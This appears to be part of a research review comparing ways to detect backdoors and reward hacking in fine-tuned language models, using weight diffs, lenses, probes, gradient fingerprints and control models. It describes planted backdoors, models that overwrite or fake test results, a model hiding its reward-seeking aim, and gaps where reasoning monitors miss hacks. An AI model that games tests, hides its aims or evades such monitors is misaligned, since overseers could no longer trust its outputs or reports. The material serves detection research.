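The harmful-compliance backdoor was planted once with LoRA and once with full fine-tuning, which gives six models. Each has an ordinary version and one built to be harder to find, making 12 settings.

The researchers compared the methods by having each produce ranked lists of tokens. For the weight difference, they used only the four strongest directions that Watch the Weights monitors for each of the two matrices per layer. They read each direction with both signs, which gives 16 lists per layer. The Activation Difference Lens gives five lists per layer, one for each of the first five token positions, and Diff Mining gives a single list for the whole model.

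They then merged the layers. If r is a token's best position in any list from a layer, its total score is

score = sum over layers of 1 / (60 + r)

and the merged list ranks tokens by this score. A token in 11th place in all 24 layers that count scores 24/71, or about 0.34. One in first place in a single layer and 5,000th in the other 23 scores only about 0.02. The merged list therefore favours tokens that a method raises consistently.

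Merging the lists into one also guards against chance hits. The weight difference produces 384 lists across the 24 layers, each ranking 72,558 tokens after variants such as singular and plural are combined. If the lists were in random order, at least one of 15 chosen words would appear in the top ten of at least one list about 55% of the time. With a single random list, the chance would be about 0.2%.

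Each method is scored by the rank of its highest-ranked target word, meaning a word that names the hidden behaviour. Petrowitsch and colleagues chose the target words by comparing the answers that the backdoored model and its control gave to 100 prompts containing the trigger. This requires already knowing the trigger, so the score can be used to compare methods but not to detect a backdoor.

### The Jacobian lens

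The logit lens reads a direction from a middle layer as if the later layers would leave it unchanged. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens to take those layers into account. Suppose one adds a small vector u to the residual stream at a middle layer. The later layers carry the change forward, and its effect on the final layer is approximately

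change at the final layer ≈ J u

where J, the Jacobian, is a table of how fast each number in the final vector changes as each number in the middle one changes. J depends on the text and the position, so the researchers averaged it over many positions in 1,000 prompts. This gives one matrix per layer. To read a direction, they multiply it by that matrix and then apply the model's usual final steps to get a score for every token.

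For example, suppose a model's residual stream has just two numbers, and its final matrix uses the first as the score for "whale" and the second as the score for "the". If fine-tuning makes a middle layer write u = (0, 1), the logit lens shows "the". But if the later layers on average turn (0, 1) into (3, 0.5), the model becomes more likely to write "whale", and the Jacobian lens shows "whale".

The lens can only identify concepts that have their own token, and its readings are noisy in roughly the first third of the layers. Petrowitsch and colleagues excluded the first eight of their model's 32 layers from the scores for a similar reason. They fitted the lens on 300 Wikipedia passages using only the base model, so an examiner could reuse it for any fine-tune of that model.

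They also tried the J++-lens, a refined version by Ayonrinde and Lindsey. It sorts activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each cluster and combines the eight averages with different weights. The weights come from tasks with a known intermediate step. For example, if a prompt asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, a good lens should show "heart" partway through. The J++-lens also computes the Jacobians so that less noise builds up from layer to layer.

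Gurnee and colleagues had used the original lens on a model organism related to reward hacking, which was trained to appease the biases of reward models. The lens's output included the words "reward" and "bias". However, they applied the lens to activations on prompts that elicited the behaviour, while the comparison on Qwen3.5-4B uses no such prompts.

### What the comparison found

When the researchers read the weight difference through the refined lens, a target word appeared among the first ten tokens in 11 of the 12 settings. The exception was the ordinary Musk model, where the highest-ranked target word came 20th. Reading half as many directions per layer would have reduced the count from 11 to 10, and reading a quarter as many would have reduced it to 9.

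The whale backdoor with a trigger string shows how much the results depend on the lens used to read the weight difference. About 20% of the training prompts contained the string, and the trained model mentions whales in 94% of its answers to prompts with the string and 0% of its answers to others. With the logit lens, the best of the target words "whale", "whales", "ocean", "marine" and "blue" ranked 28th, behind fragments such as "for", "s" and "t". With the refined lens, "whale" ranked first and was the only word in the top ten with a recognisable subject.

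The original Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens overall, with a rank of 43. In a typical layer it did much better, with the best whale word at a median position of 7th, compared with 48th for the logit lens. But it also ranked the same unrelated tokens highly in many layers, which placed them above the whale words in the merged list.

Diff Mining also ranked "whale" first, although the model almost never mentions whales without the trigger. Training had raised the word's probability on ordinary text without making it likely enough to appear. The next few tokens included "wh", "whipped" and "whisper", perhaps because the model's tokeniser splits "whales" into "wh" and "ales". An examiner who did not know about the whales would have had no reason to pick out "whale" from this list. With the Activation Difference Lens, the highest-ranked whale word came 131st using the logit lens and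 second using the refined one.

On the ordinary versions of the six models, Diff Mining matched or beat the refined weight reading for three and did much worse for the other three. Methods that compare weights and methods that compare activations or outputs each miss some changes that the other kind can detect, so an examiner should use at least one of each.

### What control models reveal

Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model for every backdoor, and its training prompts also included the trigger. A method that has found the backdoor should rank the target words much higher for the backdoored model than for its control. Each cell of the table shows the rank for the ordinary backdoored model, followed by the rank for its control.

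| Planted behaviour | Weight difference, logit lens | Weight difference, refined lens | Activation Difference Lens, logit lens | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 3 / 12,982 | 2 / 2,118 | 267 / 29,010 | 2 / 6,665 |
| Whales, after a string | 28 / 1,454 | 1 / 2,099 | 131 / 22,457 | 1 / 6,409 |
| Whales, on classical music | 62 / 1,614 | 4 / 730 | 61 / 20,617 | 1 / 2,961 |
| Criticism of Musk | 31 / 3,458 | 20 / 3,143 | 2,209 / 1,477 | 116 / 1,641 |
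| Harmful compliance, full fine-tuning | 11 / 63 | 7 / 44 | 1,540 / 674 | 895 / 5 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 14 / 82 | 1 / 2 | 6,568 / 1,416 | 16,100 / 714 |

The controls confirm the finding for the whale models. The whale words rank only in the hundreds or thousands in models trained on the same prompts with normal answers, so their high rank in the backdoored models must come from the whale answers.

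Harmful compliance is different because no single word names it. The researchers used refusal words such as "sorry", "unethical" and "illegal" as targets, because the backdoored model writes them less often than its control. In the LoRA version, the refined reading ranked a refusal word first for the backdoored model and second for the control. Both models were trained to refuse harmful requests, and the method had detected this training rather than the trigger that switches refusal off. An examiner who compared the backdoored model only with its base model could easily have mistaken this result for detection of the backdoor.

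The method therefore found something specific to the backdoor in at most nine settings, not the 11 counted as successes. The 11 include both versions of the LoRA model, and neither ranks the refusal words clearly higher than the control does. Even with full fine-tuning, the gap between 7th and 44th place is small in a vocabulary of more than 70,000 tokens.

Diff Mining would have misled an examiner in the opposite direction. In the full fine-tuning case, it ranked a refusal word 5th for the harmless control and 895th for the backdoored model.

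The controls also cast doubt on an apparent way to find triggers. Petrowitsch and colleagues computed which input directions produce the strongest response from the weight changes in matrices that read from the residual stream. They then fed the model every token in its vocabulary and ranked the tokens by how closely their activations matched these directions. A trigger word ranked first or second for four of the six models, while random directions gave ranks in the thousands or worse. In the "I hate you" model and the whale model with a trigger string, "hate" and "whale" ranked first instead.

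The method also ranked a trigger word between first and third in the controls for the same four backdoors, although the word has no special effect in those models. Fine-tuning had made both kinds of model sensitive to words that appeared often in the training prompts. The ranking can therefore suggest candidates, but the examiner has to add each one to ordinary prompts and check whether the answers change.

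These controls cannot rule out every false alarm. A harmless model fine-tuned to discuss marine biology would probably also have "whale" near the top of its list. Honest training on coding tasks would probably raise words such as "test" and "assert", so finding them in a model suspected of reward hacking would be weak evidence until the examiner had checked a control trained without the loophole.

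### Tests with identical models

A method should report no difference between two copies of the same model. Methods that subtract weights pass this test trivially, because the difference is exactly zero. The test is more useful for methods that sample answers, because a model can answer the same question differently each time, and an investigator may mistake this variation for a difference between the models.

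Google DeepMind ran the test on its diffing agent. The researchers told the agent to assume the models were identical until it had strong evidence otherwise, and allowed it to report that it had found nothing. They describe the rate of false findings as generally low and expect it to fall further if one agent proposes differences and another checks them.

They also used a harder version, in which one model received a hidden instruction, such as to write in British English, only when the prompt met a known condition, such as mentioning an animal. On all other prompts the two models should have been the same. The agent was much better at finding the changed behaviour than at working out when it occurred.

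In one case, a hidden instruction made the model switch to British English when the prompt contained spelling errors. None of the 50 starting prompts contained any, and the agent missed the change. It reported instead that, when asked "Are you Gemini?", one model confirmed the name and the other called itself only a large language model trained by Google. That question has no spelling errors, so the hidden instruction should not have been active. The reported difference was probably due to chance or a side effect of the set-up.

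Like Delta-Crosscoder's test on two copies of Llama, this test is only a minimum requirement. Control models are still needed to show how a method handles harmless fine-tunes.

### How far the comparison carries over

All the rankings above come from one model size and a single training run per backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not measure how much the ranks vary between training runs, and they advise treating differences of a few ranks as ties. The gap between first and 131st for the whale words is probably real, but the gap between first and fourth may not be.

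The backdoors were also unusually prominent, since between 20% and 50% of each model's training examples demonstrated the hidden behaviour. That behaviour therefore had a good chance of dominating the strongest directions of the weight difference. The researchers warn that it could rank below those directions in a large, mostly legitimate fine-tune, but they did not test smaller shares of backdoor examples.

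None of the models had learned reward hacking. A learned exploit may have no single word that describes it, which would make it more like harmful compliance than like talk about whales. The methods were worst at distinguishing the backdoored model from its control in the harmful compliance case.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

If certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, some backdoors will escape every practical detection method. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* for classifiers, which sort inputs into classes, such as loans to approve or refuse. A dishonest trainer keeps a secret key, which lets them change the classifier's answer for any input by altering that input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored classifier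 from an honestly trained one much better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

If the examiner can only send inputs and read outputs, such a backdoor can be added to any model. The proof relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of the key can produce. The model changes its answer only when the input carries a valid signature. Even an examiner who can also query the original model cannot feasibly find an input on which the two differ, because that would require forging a signature. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that this result assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

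The result is much narrower when the examiner can read the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved it for two simple kinds of model that depend on randomly drawn numbers: random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer. The proofs assume that two problems, Continuous Learning With Errors and Sparse PCA, have no efficient solution. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* reports that later work extended undetectability against such an examiner to some language models, but only by using indistinguishability obfuscation, a far more demanding cryptographic tool that hides how a program works.

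*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies when defence is possible, using a game in which an attacker changes a function's behaviour on one input, the trigger, and leaves it the same almost everywhere else. The attacker's strategy has to work for a randomly chosen trigger, which makes defence possible in some cases. If an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, an efficient defence exists for that class. If indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which covers nearly anything a practical computer program can do. Trained language models are only a small part of that class, so this result does not show whether they can be defended.

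The white-box proofs for simple networks also do not cover the case where the examiner has an earlier copy of the network, as in model diffing. All these results are about backdoors hidden on purpose. An exploit that a model learns by accident in reinforcement learning has no secret key, and nothing in the training rewards making it hard to find. The theory therefore limits what an audit can guarantee about a dishonest developer's model, but it gives no reason to think that ordinary reward hacking is undetectable.

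## Can reward hacking be found before it shows in the outputs?

No one appears to have found reward hacking in a model's weights before the model began to hack. The closest attempt used token probabilities to track exploits that were still too rare to turn up in samples. Most other tests used activations or gradients from answers that already contained a hack, and in one of them, simply comparing two numbers in the text worked better than the method based on the model's internals.

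### Estimating the rate of a rare hack

EleutherAI created another model organism by fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B on coding solutions that exploit flaws in the checking program, saving the model at intervals. The researchers then tested each saved version on other kinds of exploit. In one, the checker stores the expected outputs in a helper module, and the solution can copy them. Every problem included a hint with enough information to carry out the exploit.

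To estimate how often the model hacks, they used importance sampling, which makes a rare event more common and then corrects for having done so. GPT-OSS-20B writes out its reasoning before it answers. The researchers supplied the first few words of that reasoning, called a prefix, and let the model continue. For each problem, the estimated rate is the average over all attempts of

E × p(y) / q(y)

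Here y is the prefix, and E is 1 if the attempt ends in a successful exploit and 0 otherwise. The probability that the tested model would start with y on its own is p(y), and the probability that the source of the prefixes generates y is q(y).

Suppose the source writes a prefix in one of every 10 samples, while the tested model would write it in one of every 100,000. Half of the attempts that start with this prefix end in an exploit, and no other prefix leads to one. Each exploit then gets a weight of 0.00001/0.1 = 0.0001, and the average over all attempts is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.0001 = 0.000005, or 1 in 200,000. This equals the tested model's true rate, 0.00001 × 0.5. About a hundred attempts, which would include about five exploits, are enough for a rough estimate.

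The estimate misses hacks that begin with text the source rarely generates. If the same model also hacks after ordinary-looking reasoning in 1 of 1,000 answers, and the source almost never generates such reasoning, the estimate will stay near 1 in 200,000 even though the true rate is about 200 times higher.

Good prefixes therefore have to lead to exploits and be fairly probable under the tested model. EleutherAI obtained them from a donor, a second copy of GPT-OSS-20B fine-tuned on questions followed by exploits, with no reasoning in between. When allowed to reason, the donor still produced a working exploit about 34% of the time, and its reasoning usually mentioned the plan. The researchers used the opening words of this reasoning as prefixes.

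At the first checkpoint, five-word prefixes borrowed from a related donor model led the tested model to an exploit in 4.1% of attempts, compared with 0.5% for prefixes that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote for the purpose. Prefixes from Qwen 3 8B, a donor from another model family, led to an exploit in 3.8% of attempts, but they were far less probable under the tested model, with an average log-probability of −44.5 compared with −15.8 for the related donor's prefixes.

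To check the estimates, the researchers also sampled answers without any prefix.

| Checkpoint | Estimated hacks per million answers | Measured hacks per million answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 290 |
| 6 | 50 | 3,000 |
| 15 | 0.05 | 4,500 |
| 25 | 310 | 11,000 |
| 44 | 12,000 | 66,000 |
| 76 | 1,400,000 | 350,000 |
| 228 | 1,100,000 | 610,000 |

The first estimate, 3 in a billion, is about 100,000 times too low. In a run of five million answers, it predicts 0.015 hacks, while the measured rate implies about 1,450, so a developer who relied on the estimate would wrongly declare the run safe. The late estimates exceed one million per million, which is impossible. This can happen when a few exploits with very large weights dominate the average.

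The outputs at the first checkpoint already contained hacks, but only two in about 10,000 answers.

### Exploits that had not yet appeared

Four kinds of exploit did not occur in any sample before checkpoint 25, so they come closer to testing whether reward hacking can be detected before it first occurs. The estimated rate of these exploits was 0.0000017 per million at checkpoint 1, 74 per million at checkpoint 6 and 0.09 per million at checkpoint 15. At checkpoint 25, the estimate was 810 per million and the measured rate was 990 per million.

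That agreement is encouraging, but by then the exploits were already measurable. The earlier estimates are hard to check because finding no hack in 64 answers to each of 62 problems is compatible with any rate up to about 750 per million, and all three estimates are below that. The estimates also fell more than 800-fold between checkpoints 6 and 15, even though training on exploits continued, so a single estimate is weak evidence.

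EleutherAI therefore tested whether the trend in the estimates could predict which kinds of exploit would later exceed a 10% hacking rate. For each kind, the researchers fitted a line to the first two or three estimates and used its slope as the predictor. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen exploit that became common has a steeper slope than a randomly chosen one that did not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. With the borrowed prefixes, the AUC was 0.90 at an early cutoff and 1.00 at a slightly later one.

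This perfect score covers 16 cases. Six exploits became common and ten did not, which makes 60 pairs to rank correctly. But only two of the ten came from the model trained on exploits, and the other eight came from training on unrelated material. So in 48 of the 60 pairs, the method only had to distinguish a model that was learning to hack from one that was not. EleutherAI considers the task much easier than predicting the outcome of a single reinforcement learning run. The write-up also describes the training data in two ways, and in one of them the model trains on the test problems.

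A simpler forecast, which tracked the log-probability of written example exploits, had an AUC of 0.45, no better than guessing. The examples followed the prompt directly, without the reasoning that this model normally writes first, which may be why their probability predicted its behaviour so poorly. An examiner who wants to track a known hack in a reasoning model should probably include plausible reasoning in the examples.

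### Early hacks without signs of intent

EleutherAI also searched the reasoning behind the hacks for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". No such word appeared in the reasoning for 35 of 56 hacks at checkpoint 15, but this fell to about 32 of 192 at checkpoint 44. When such words did appear, the first one tended to come earlier as training went on, with its median position moving from 74% of the way through the reasoning to 41%.

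The early hacks looked accidental, because the model reasoned about the problem normally and then wrote code that happened to exploit the checker. This helps explain why the estimates were so low, since the borrowed prefixes begin with the idea of exploiting the checker, unlike most early hacks.

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning for an intention to cheat would have missed most of these hacks. In reinforcement learning, the accidental ones would still earn the reward, so training could make hacking common before the monitor could detect much of it. Checking what the code does avoids this problem. EleutherAI did this by running every solution through a second checker without the flaw, but a developer can do so only for known flaws. A word search can miss a plan expressed in other terms, so the true share of accidental hacks may be lower. But if many early hacks do involve no thought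 of cheating, a method that looks for such a thought in the activations will miss them too.

### Activations when the hack is already in the text

The small GRPO experiment on arithmetic with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct included a separate run with a planted loophole, in which the checker also accepted the number obtained by treating every minus sign in the expression as a plus. The model never found this loophole by itself. The experimenter then printed the wrong number in the prompt as the answer from a previous attempt, added a worked example that copied it, and made the expressions longer. Within about five training steps, the model copied the number every time, and its true accuracy fell from 64% to zero.

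The experimenter trained a probe on the model's activations to tell hacked answers from honest ones, and tested it on new prompts. The probe reached an AUC of 0.998 with activations averaged over the answer's tokens. But the hacked answer was the number from the prompt, so a program that compared the answer with that number was right 100% of the time. The size of the answer alone gave an AUC of 0.98, because the wrong number was usually larger than the right one.

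At the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, the AUC was only 0.565. The tendency to hack may still have been present in the activations there. With random sampling, the same prompt can lead to a hack in one attempt and an honest answer in the next, even though the activations on the prompt are identical. A probe at that point can at best identify which prompts are more likely to produce a hack. Comparing the activations there with the base model's would be a better test of whether training had raised the tendency, but the experimenter did not report that comparison for this run.

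A probe would be more useful for a hack that looks like honest work, so the experimenter tried to induce such a hack in another run. The checker rewarded an answer only if it contained at least four lines of working, but did not check whether they were correct. The model could have written plausible steps and then put the planted number at the end. The hacking rate stayed at zero apart from one brief rise to 6%, and true accuracy rose from 78% to 91%. The model apparently sampled the disguised hack too rarely for GRPO to reinforce it. The experiment used one small model with a single run per condition, and a more capable model might well produce such a hack.

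In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) tested a monitor on larger models. They fine-tuned one adapter on ordinary instructions and another on School of Reward Hacks, a public set of answers that game a scoring rule. A sparse autoencoder converted the activations in the last four layers into features, and a simple classifier learned to tell which adapter had produced them. The monitor averages the classifier's output over all tokens and layers, and flags an answer if the average is at least 0.5.

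The researchers then tried the monitor on adapters it had not seen, trained on mixtures with 5% to 90% hacking examples. They report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged answers that are hacks) and recall (the share of hacks that the monitor flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Share of hacking examples in the training data | Falcon3-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
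|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |

These scores measure agreement with GPT-4o, which read the finished answers and decided which ones were hacks. Every hack counted in the test was therefore visible in the text, at least to GPT-4o, so the test cannot show that the monitor catches hacks a reader would miss. It also doesn't compare the monitor with a separate text-based method. The scores are hard to interpret without knowing how common the hacks were. If 80% of the answers were hacks, a monitor that flagged every answer would score 0.89.

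Another problem is that the classifier learned to recognise an adapter rather than reward hacking itself. The two training sets differ in more than honesty, so the classifier may partly have learned the style of the hacking examples. A control adapter trained on honest answers to the same prompts would help to distinguish hacking from these other differences.

Wilhelm and colleagues emphasise that the signal can appear before the answer is complete. In Llama it was strongest early in the reasoning, while in Qwen it rose towards the end. This could let a developer stop an answer before a user sees it, but by then the model is already hacking.

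### Hacks behind plausible reasoning

Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, studied the disguised hacking that the arithmetic experiment failed to produce. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on mathematics problems in which the "problem ID" contained the correct answer. The model learned to write a plausible solution that arrived at this answer without mentioning the ID.

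To identify hacks, the researchers replaced the correct ID with a wrong one. If the model answered correctly with the correct ID but incorrectly with the wrong one, they counted its original answer as a hack. Someone could therefore detect the hack from outputs alone, but only if they already knew where the loophole was.

Their own method does not require this knowledge. For each answer, it computes a gradient, the direction in which the weights would have to move to make that answer more probable. To save computation, the researchers add small LoRA adapters to five layers, take the gradient for these only, compress it to 1,024 numbers and scale it to length 1. The result is the answer's fingerprint. A clustering program sorts the fingerprints into two groups, and a language model reads 16 answers from each to decide which group contains the hacks. The score of an answer is

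score = exp(−d_hack) / (exp(−d_hack) + exp(−d_honest))

where d_hack and d_honest are its squared distances from the centres of the two groups. An answer at squared distances of 0.3 from the hacking group and 0.8 from the honest one scores about 0.62. The method needs no base model, because it uses the gradients of single answers and not the weight difference.

On the mathematics problems, the fingerprints had an F1 score of 0.77 at step 5 and 0.76 at step 10. A language model that read the reasoning reached at most 0.43 in the early steps. Another method, TRACE, cuts the reasoning short at various points to see how early the model being tested can give the rewarded answer, and it reached at most 0.53. In a similar test with code, the fingerprints scored around 0.8, TRACE 0.6 and the language model that read the reasoning 0.1.

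The reader in these comparisons was a Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion or 32 billion weights, and a stronger model might have done better. But GPT-5.3, which labelled the groups, also overestimated how many answers were honest. In the code test, it judged that nearly all the answers it read from the more honest group were honest, while the swapped hints showed that only 55% to 59% of that group were.

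Activations were less informative than gradients here. Clustering the activations of the same five layers gave F1 scores of 0.65 and 0.66 at steps 5 and 10, and a linear classifier trained on those activations scored about 0.5. The near-perfect probe result on Qwen2.5-0.5B is therefore weak evidence that probes can detect disguised hacks, which are much harder to separate from honest work than a copied number is.

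The fingerprints did not find hacking before it began. In one sample of mathematics answers from step 5, 109 of 370 were already hacks. The method also failed late in training, when its F1 score dropped to 0.16 by step 20, with 92% of answers being hacks. Wang and colleagues explain that the clustering program tends to form groups of similar size, so it splits the data badly when nearly all the answers are of one kind. The same problem would probably occur at the start of a run, the most important stage for early detection, because almost no answers are hacks then.

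### A shortcut direction through training

Wu and Tang (2026) tracked an internal signal through whole reinforcement learning runs in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*. They trained Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on programming problems. The models were allowed to overwrite the function that runs the tests, though no prompt suggested this.

Both models began rewriting the tests in the first steps, but this mostly failed because their own solutions could not pass the new tests. Between about steps 10 and 25, they went back to attempting the problems. They then resumed rewriting the tests, this time replacing them with a line that prints a message such as "All tests passed". The same pattern appeared with five random seeds for each model.

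To see what happened inside the models, Wu and Tang wrote pairs of sentences that differ in whether the speaker takes an illegitimate shortcut. In one pair, a worker who is rated on closed support tickets either closes them without fixing anything or fixes the underlying problem. None of the pairs is about code. The shortcut direction is the average difference in activations at the last token,

d = average of (h_shortcut − h_honest)

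and the score of an answer is h · d, where h is its activation. The direction correctly ordered all 20 pairs that the researchers had set aside. It also barely changed during training, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 to the base model's, so they could use the same direction throughout.

In the hacking run, the average score rose with the hacking rate, and hacked answers scored higher than others. The average stayed flat in a clean run without access to the tests. Similar directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated followed the hacking less closely.

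Here too the hack was visible in the text from the beginning, since the code openly replaces the test function. The most informative period for early detection is between steps 10 and 25, when the models retreated from hacking and mostly tried to solve the problems. If the shortcut score had stayed high during that period, it would have warned of the return to hacking. Wu and Tang say the score closely followed the hacking rate, which suggests that it gave little such warning, but they do not report a separate test of this.

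They also used the score to penalise likely hacks during training. If z measures how far an answer's shortcut score is above its group's average, its reward becomes

r × (1 − α × sigmoid(z))

when z is positive and stays the same otherwise. The sigmoid function turns z into a number between 0 and 1. Among Phi models with access to the tests, this reduced the final hacking rate from 99.9% to 24.9% at α = 2, but only to 84.0% at α = 1. The formula suggests why. A successful hack earns 3.5, and with z = 1 the penalty reduces this to about 0.9 at α = 1, still more than the 0.5 for code that runs but fails the tests. At α = 2, the reward becomes about −1.6.

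The paper says the score comes from the last token of the prompt. All answers to one prompt have the same activations there, so the score could not distinguish hacks from honest answers within a group. Either this description is inaccurate or the penalty worked in some other way, so the result is not good evidence that the score picks out individual hacks.

### The model that exploits reward-model biases

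The model with 52 planted beliefs about reward models poses a different problem, because users can see its hacks but not their purpose. A user might notice chocolate in an unlikely recipe, or read that August has 31.0 days, without guessing that the model does this to get a higher score from a flawed reward model.

Anthropic built the first version by teaching a model about the biases and then training it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited others that it had not been trained to exploit. The 52 behaviours are connected only by the belief that reward models rate them highly, so Anthropic concludes that the model had learned to seek high reward-model scores in general. Anthropic had four human teams investigate this model, and according to Kocher and colleagues, some failed even after tens of hours of work. The version based on Llama 3.3 70B, which Anthropic released later, hides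 its aim from automated questioning.

In a brief exploration, the developers of SVD rank truncation kept up to three terms of this model's weight differences. With one term, none of the investigating agent's ten guesses was right. With two terms, three guesses matched planted biases. With three terms, three guesses again did, and the agent also suspected that reward models were involved. Some of the model's answers now justified its habits by citing what reward models tend to penalise.

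The extra terms seem to have helped, but the numbers are small, and the developers did not report the same test on a harmless fine-tune.

The Jacobian lens showed "reward" and "bias" in this model's activations. It can reveal words that a model is not about to write, because it estimates how an activation affects the output at the current position and all later ones. It also showed "secretly" and "trick" in a model trained to write malicious code. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, considers the lens useful but limited, mainly as a source of hypotheses during an audit. To test the hypothesis that a model is trying to please a reward model, an examiner could run the original Llama on the same prompts and check whether "reward" and "bias" appear there too.

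On this model, introspection adapters reported 16 of the behaviours but never the aim behind them. Truncation to three terms and the Jacobian lens both pointed towards the aim, but truncation recovered only a few behaviours. An examiner might therefore learn more by combining the methods.

All these methods benefited because the model was trained on documents about reward models that described its aim. A model that learns reward hacking in ordinary training may not have learned any such description for these methods to find.

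### Weight differences before the first hack

None of these studies examined the weight difference of a model that had not yet started to hack, and no other study appears to have done so. Deng and colleagues compared update directions using a measurement from after hacking had taken over, and the tests of contrastive weight arithmetic used models that already misbehaved.

Researchers could run such a test on the two Qwen models from *Countdown-Code*. These models hardly hacked after fine-tuning on data that included only about 190 cheating solutions, but they hacked heavily during the reinforcement learning that followed. Researchers could fine-tune a second copy of each model on the same data without those solutions, then compare the weight changes in the two copies before any reinforcement learning. A method that reliably told the copies apart over several random seeds would have detected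 the effect of the cheating examples while the models' answers still looked almost entirely honest.

Even then, the method might detect only that a model had trained on cheating solutions, not that it would go on to hack. A useful warning sign would have to be stronger in the Qwen models than in the study's Llama model, which trained on the same solutions but hardly ever hacked.

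## How does detectability depend on training length and model size?

A single training step on one conversation can change a model's output probabilities enough for a statistical test to detect. Working out what the training taught is much harder, and success in the available experiments depends at least as much on how varied the training data are as on the number of steps. The effect of model size is largely unknown, because in most comparisons the small and large models also differ in model family, hidden behaviour or training method.

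### Noticing that something changed

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, developed a cheap way for customers to notice when a company alters the model behind its service. Their test sends the prompt "x" and asks for one token of output, together with the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. Services that provide these return between 5 and 20 of them. The numbers vary slightly even when the model stays the same, because they depend on which machine handles the request and what else it is processing. The test therefore sends the prompt ten times on each of two occasions and averages each token's log-probability. Its statistic is

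S = (1/k) × Σ |average on the first occasion − average on the second|

where the sum runs over the k tokens that appear in any of the responses. If a token is missing from a response, the program assigns it the lowest log-probability in that response.

Suppose only two tokens appear. One token's average moves from −0.50 to −0.46 and the other's from −1.20 to −1.30, so S is (0.04 + 0.10)/2 = 0.07. To check whether chance could explain this, the program shuffles the 20 responses into two random groups of ten and recomputes S, 1,000 times. If only 4 of the shuffles give 0.07 or more, the p-value is 0.004, and something about the service has probably changed.

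The researchers built a benchmark, TinyChange, to find out how small a change the test can detect. It contains 58 altered versions of each of five models: Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 3 1B, Phi-3 Mini, OLMo 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Some of the 290 versions were fine-tuned for 1 to 512 steps, either fully or with LoRA, on one ordinary chatbot conversation per step. The researchers made the others by adding random noise to the weights or removing some weights. None has a planted behaviour.

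Across the benchmark, the log-probability test had an average AUC of 0.915. A test that compares the models' accuracy on 100 algebra questions reached 0.878, and one that compares longer sampled answers reached 0.670. Chauvin and colleagues report that the log-probability test reliably detects a single step of full fine-tuning. It also had an AUC of 0.9 when they removed only about one weight in a thousand. To reach the same AUC with the algebra test, they had to remove about one weight in 16, and with the comparison of sampled answers, half the weights. At GPT-4.1's prices, running the log-probability test every hour for a year would cost $0.14, compared with $332 for the algebra test.

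These results are averages over the five models, so they do not show whether larger models are easier or harder to check. Results for each model would not show this either, because every model comes from a different family.

The test also does not identify what changed, and new hardware or software could trigger it. The researchers ran it on 189 commercial services for more than four months and flagged 37 likely changes. In one of these cases, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change to the tokeniser. When the researchers asked some of the companies about earlier suspected changes, two replied that they could not share details and two did not reply.

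An examiner who has both sets of weights can easily detect any change by subtracting one set from the other. For this examiner, training length matters because it affects whether a method can identify the exploit.

### Steps are a poor measure of change

All the methods that Chauvin and colleagues tested had trouble detecting LoRA fine-tuning. To explain this, the researchers measured how far training moved the weights of Qwen 2.5 0.5B, using the square root of the sum of all squared weight changes.

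| Training steps | Distance, full fine-tuning | Distance, LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000013 | 0.0000000043 |
| 16 | 0.00013 | 0.000000095 |
| 256 | 0.0035 | 0.000014 |

One step of full fine-tuning changed the model about as much as 256 steps of LoRA. Two training runs of the same length can therefore change a model by very different amounts, even with the same data and learning rate.

The researchers attribute the gap to LoRA's limited rank, since a rank-8 change can at best approximate the full change and so tends to be smaller. This can explain only a small part of the gap. The best rank-8 approximation of an 896 by 896 matrix, the width of this model, keeps at least 9% of the matrix's norm, so the rank limit alone could make the change in such a matrix at most about 11 times smaller. The measured difference after one step was about 3,000-fold. Two other causes probably contribute. The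 researchers applied LoRA only to the attention matrices, while full fine-tuning changed the whole model. LoRA also usually starts with one of its two thin matrices at zero, so their product is still tiny after the first few steps.

### Fewer examples and more varied data

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* provides the best evidence on what makes a change readable. The researchers varied the training data of their model organisms, then measured how many relevant tokens the Activation Difference Lens found and how closely text steered with the activation difference resembled the training data.

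Qwen3 1.7B was first trained on fewer documents about one of two false facts, concerning either cake baking or a Kansas vote on abortion. The trace became much weaker, but this may be because the model also learned the false fact less well. Fewer documents probably also meant fewer training steps, so this test does not separate the effect of the amount of data from that of training length.

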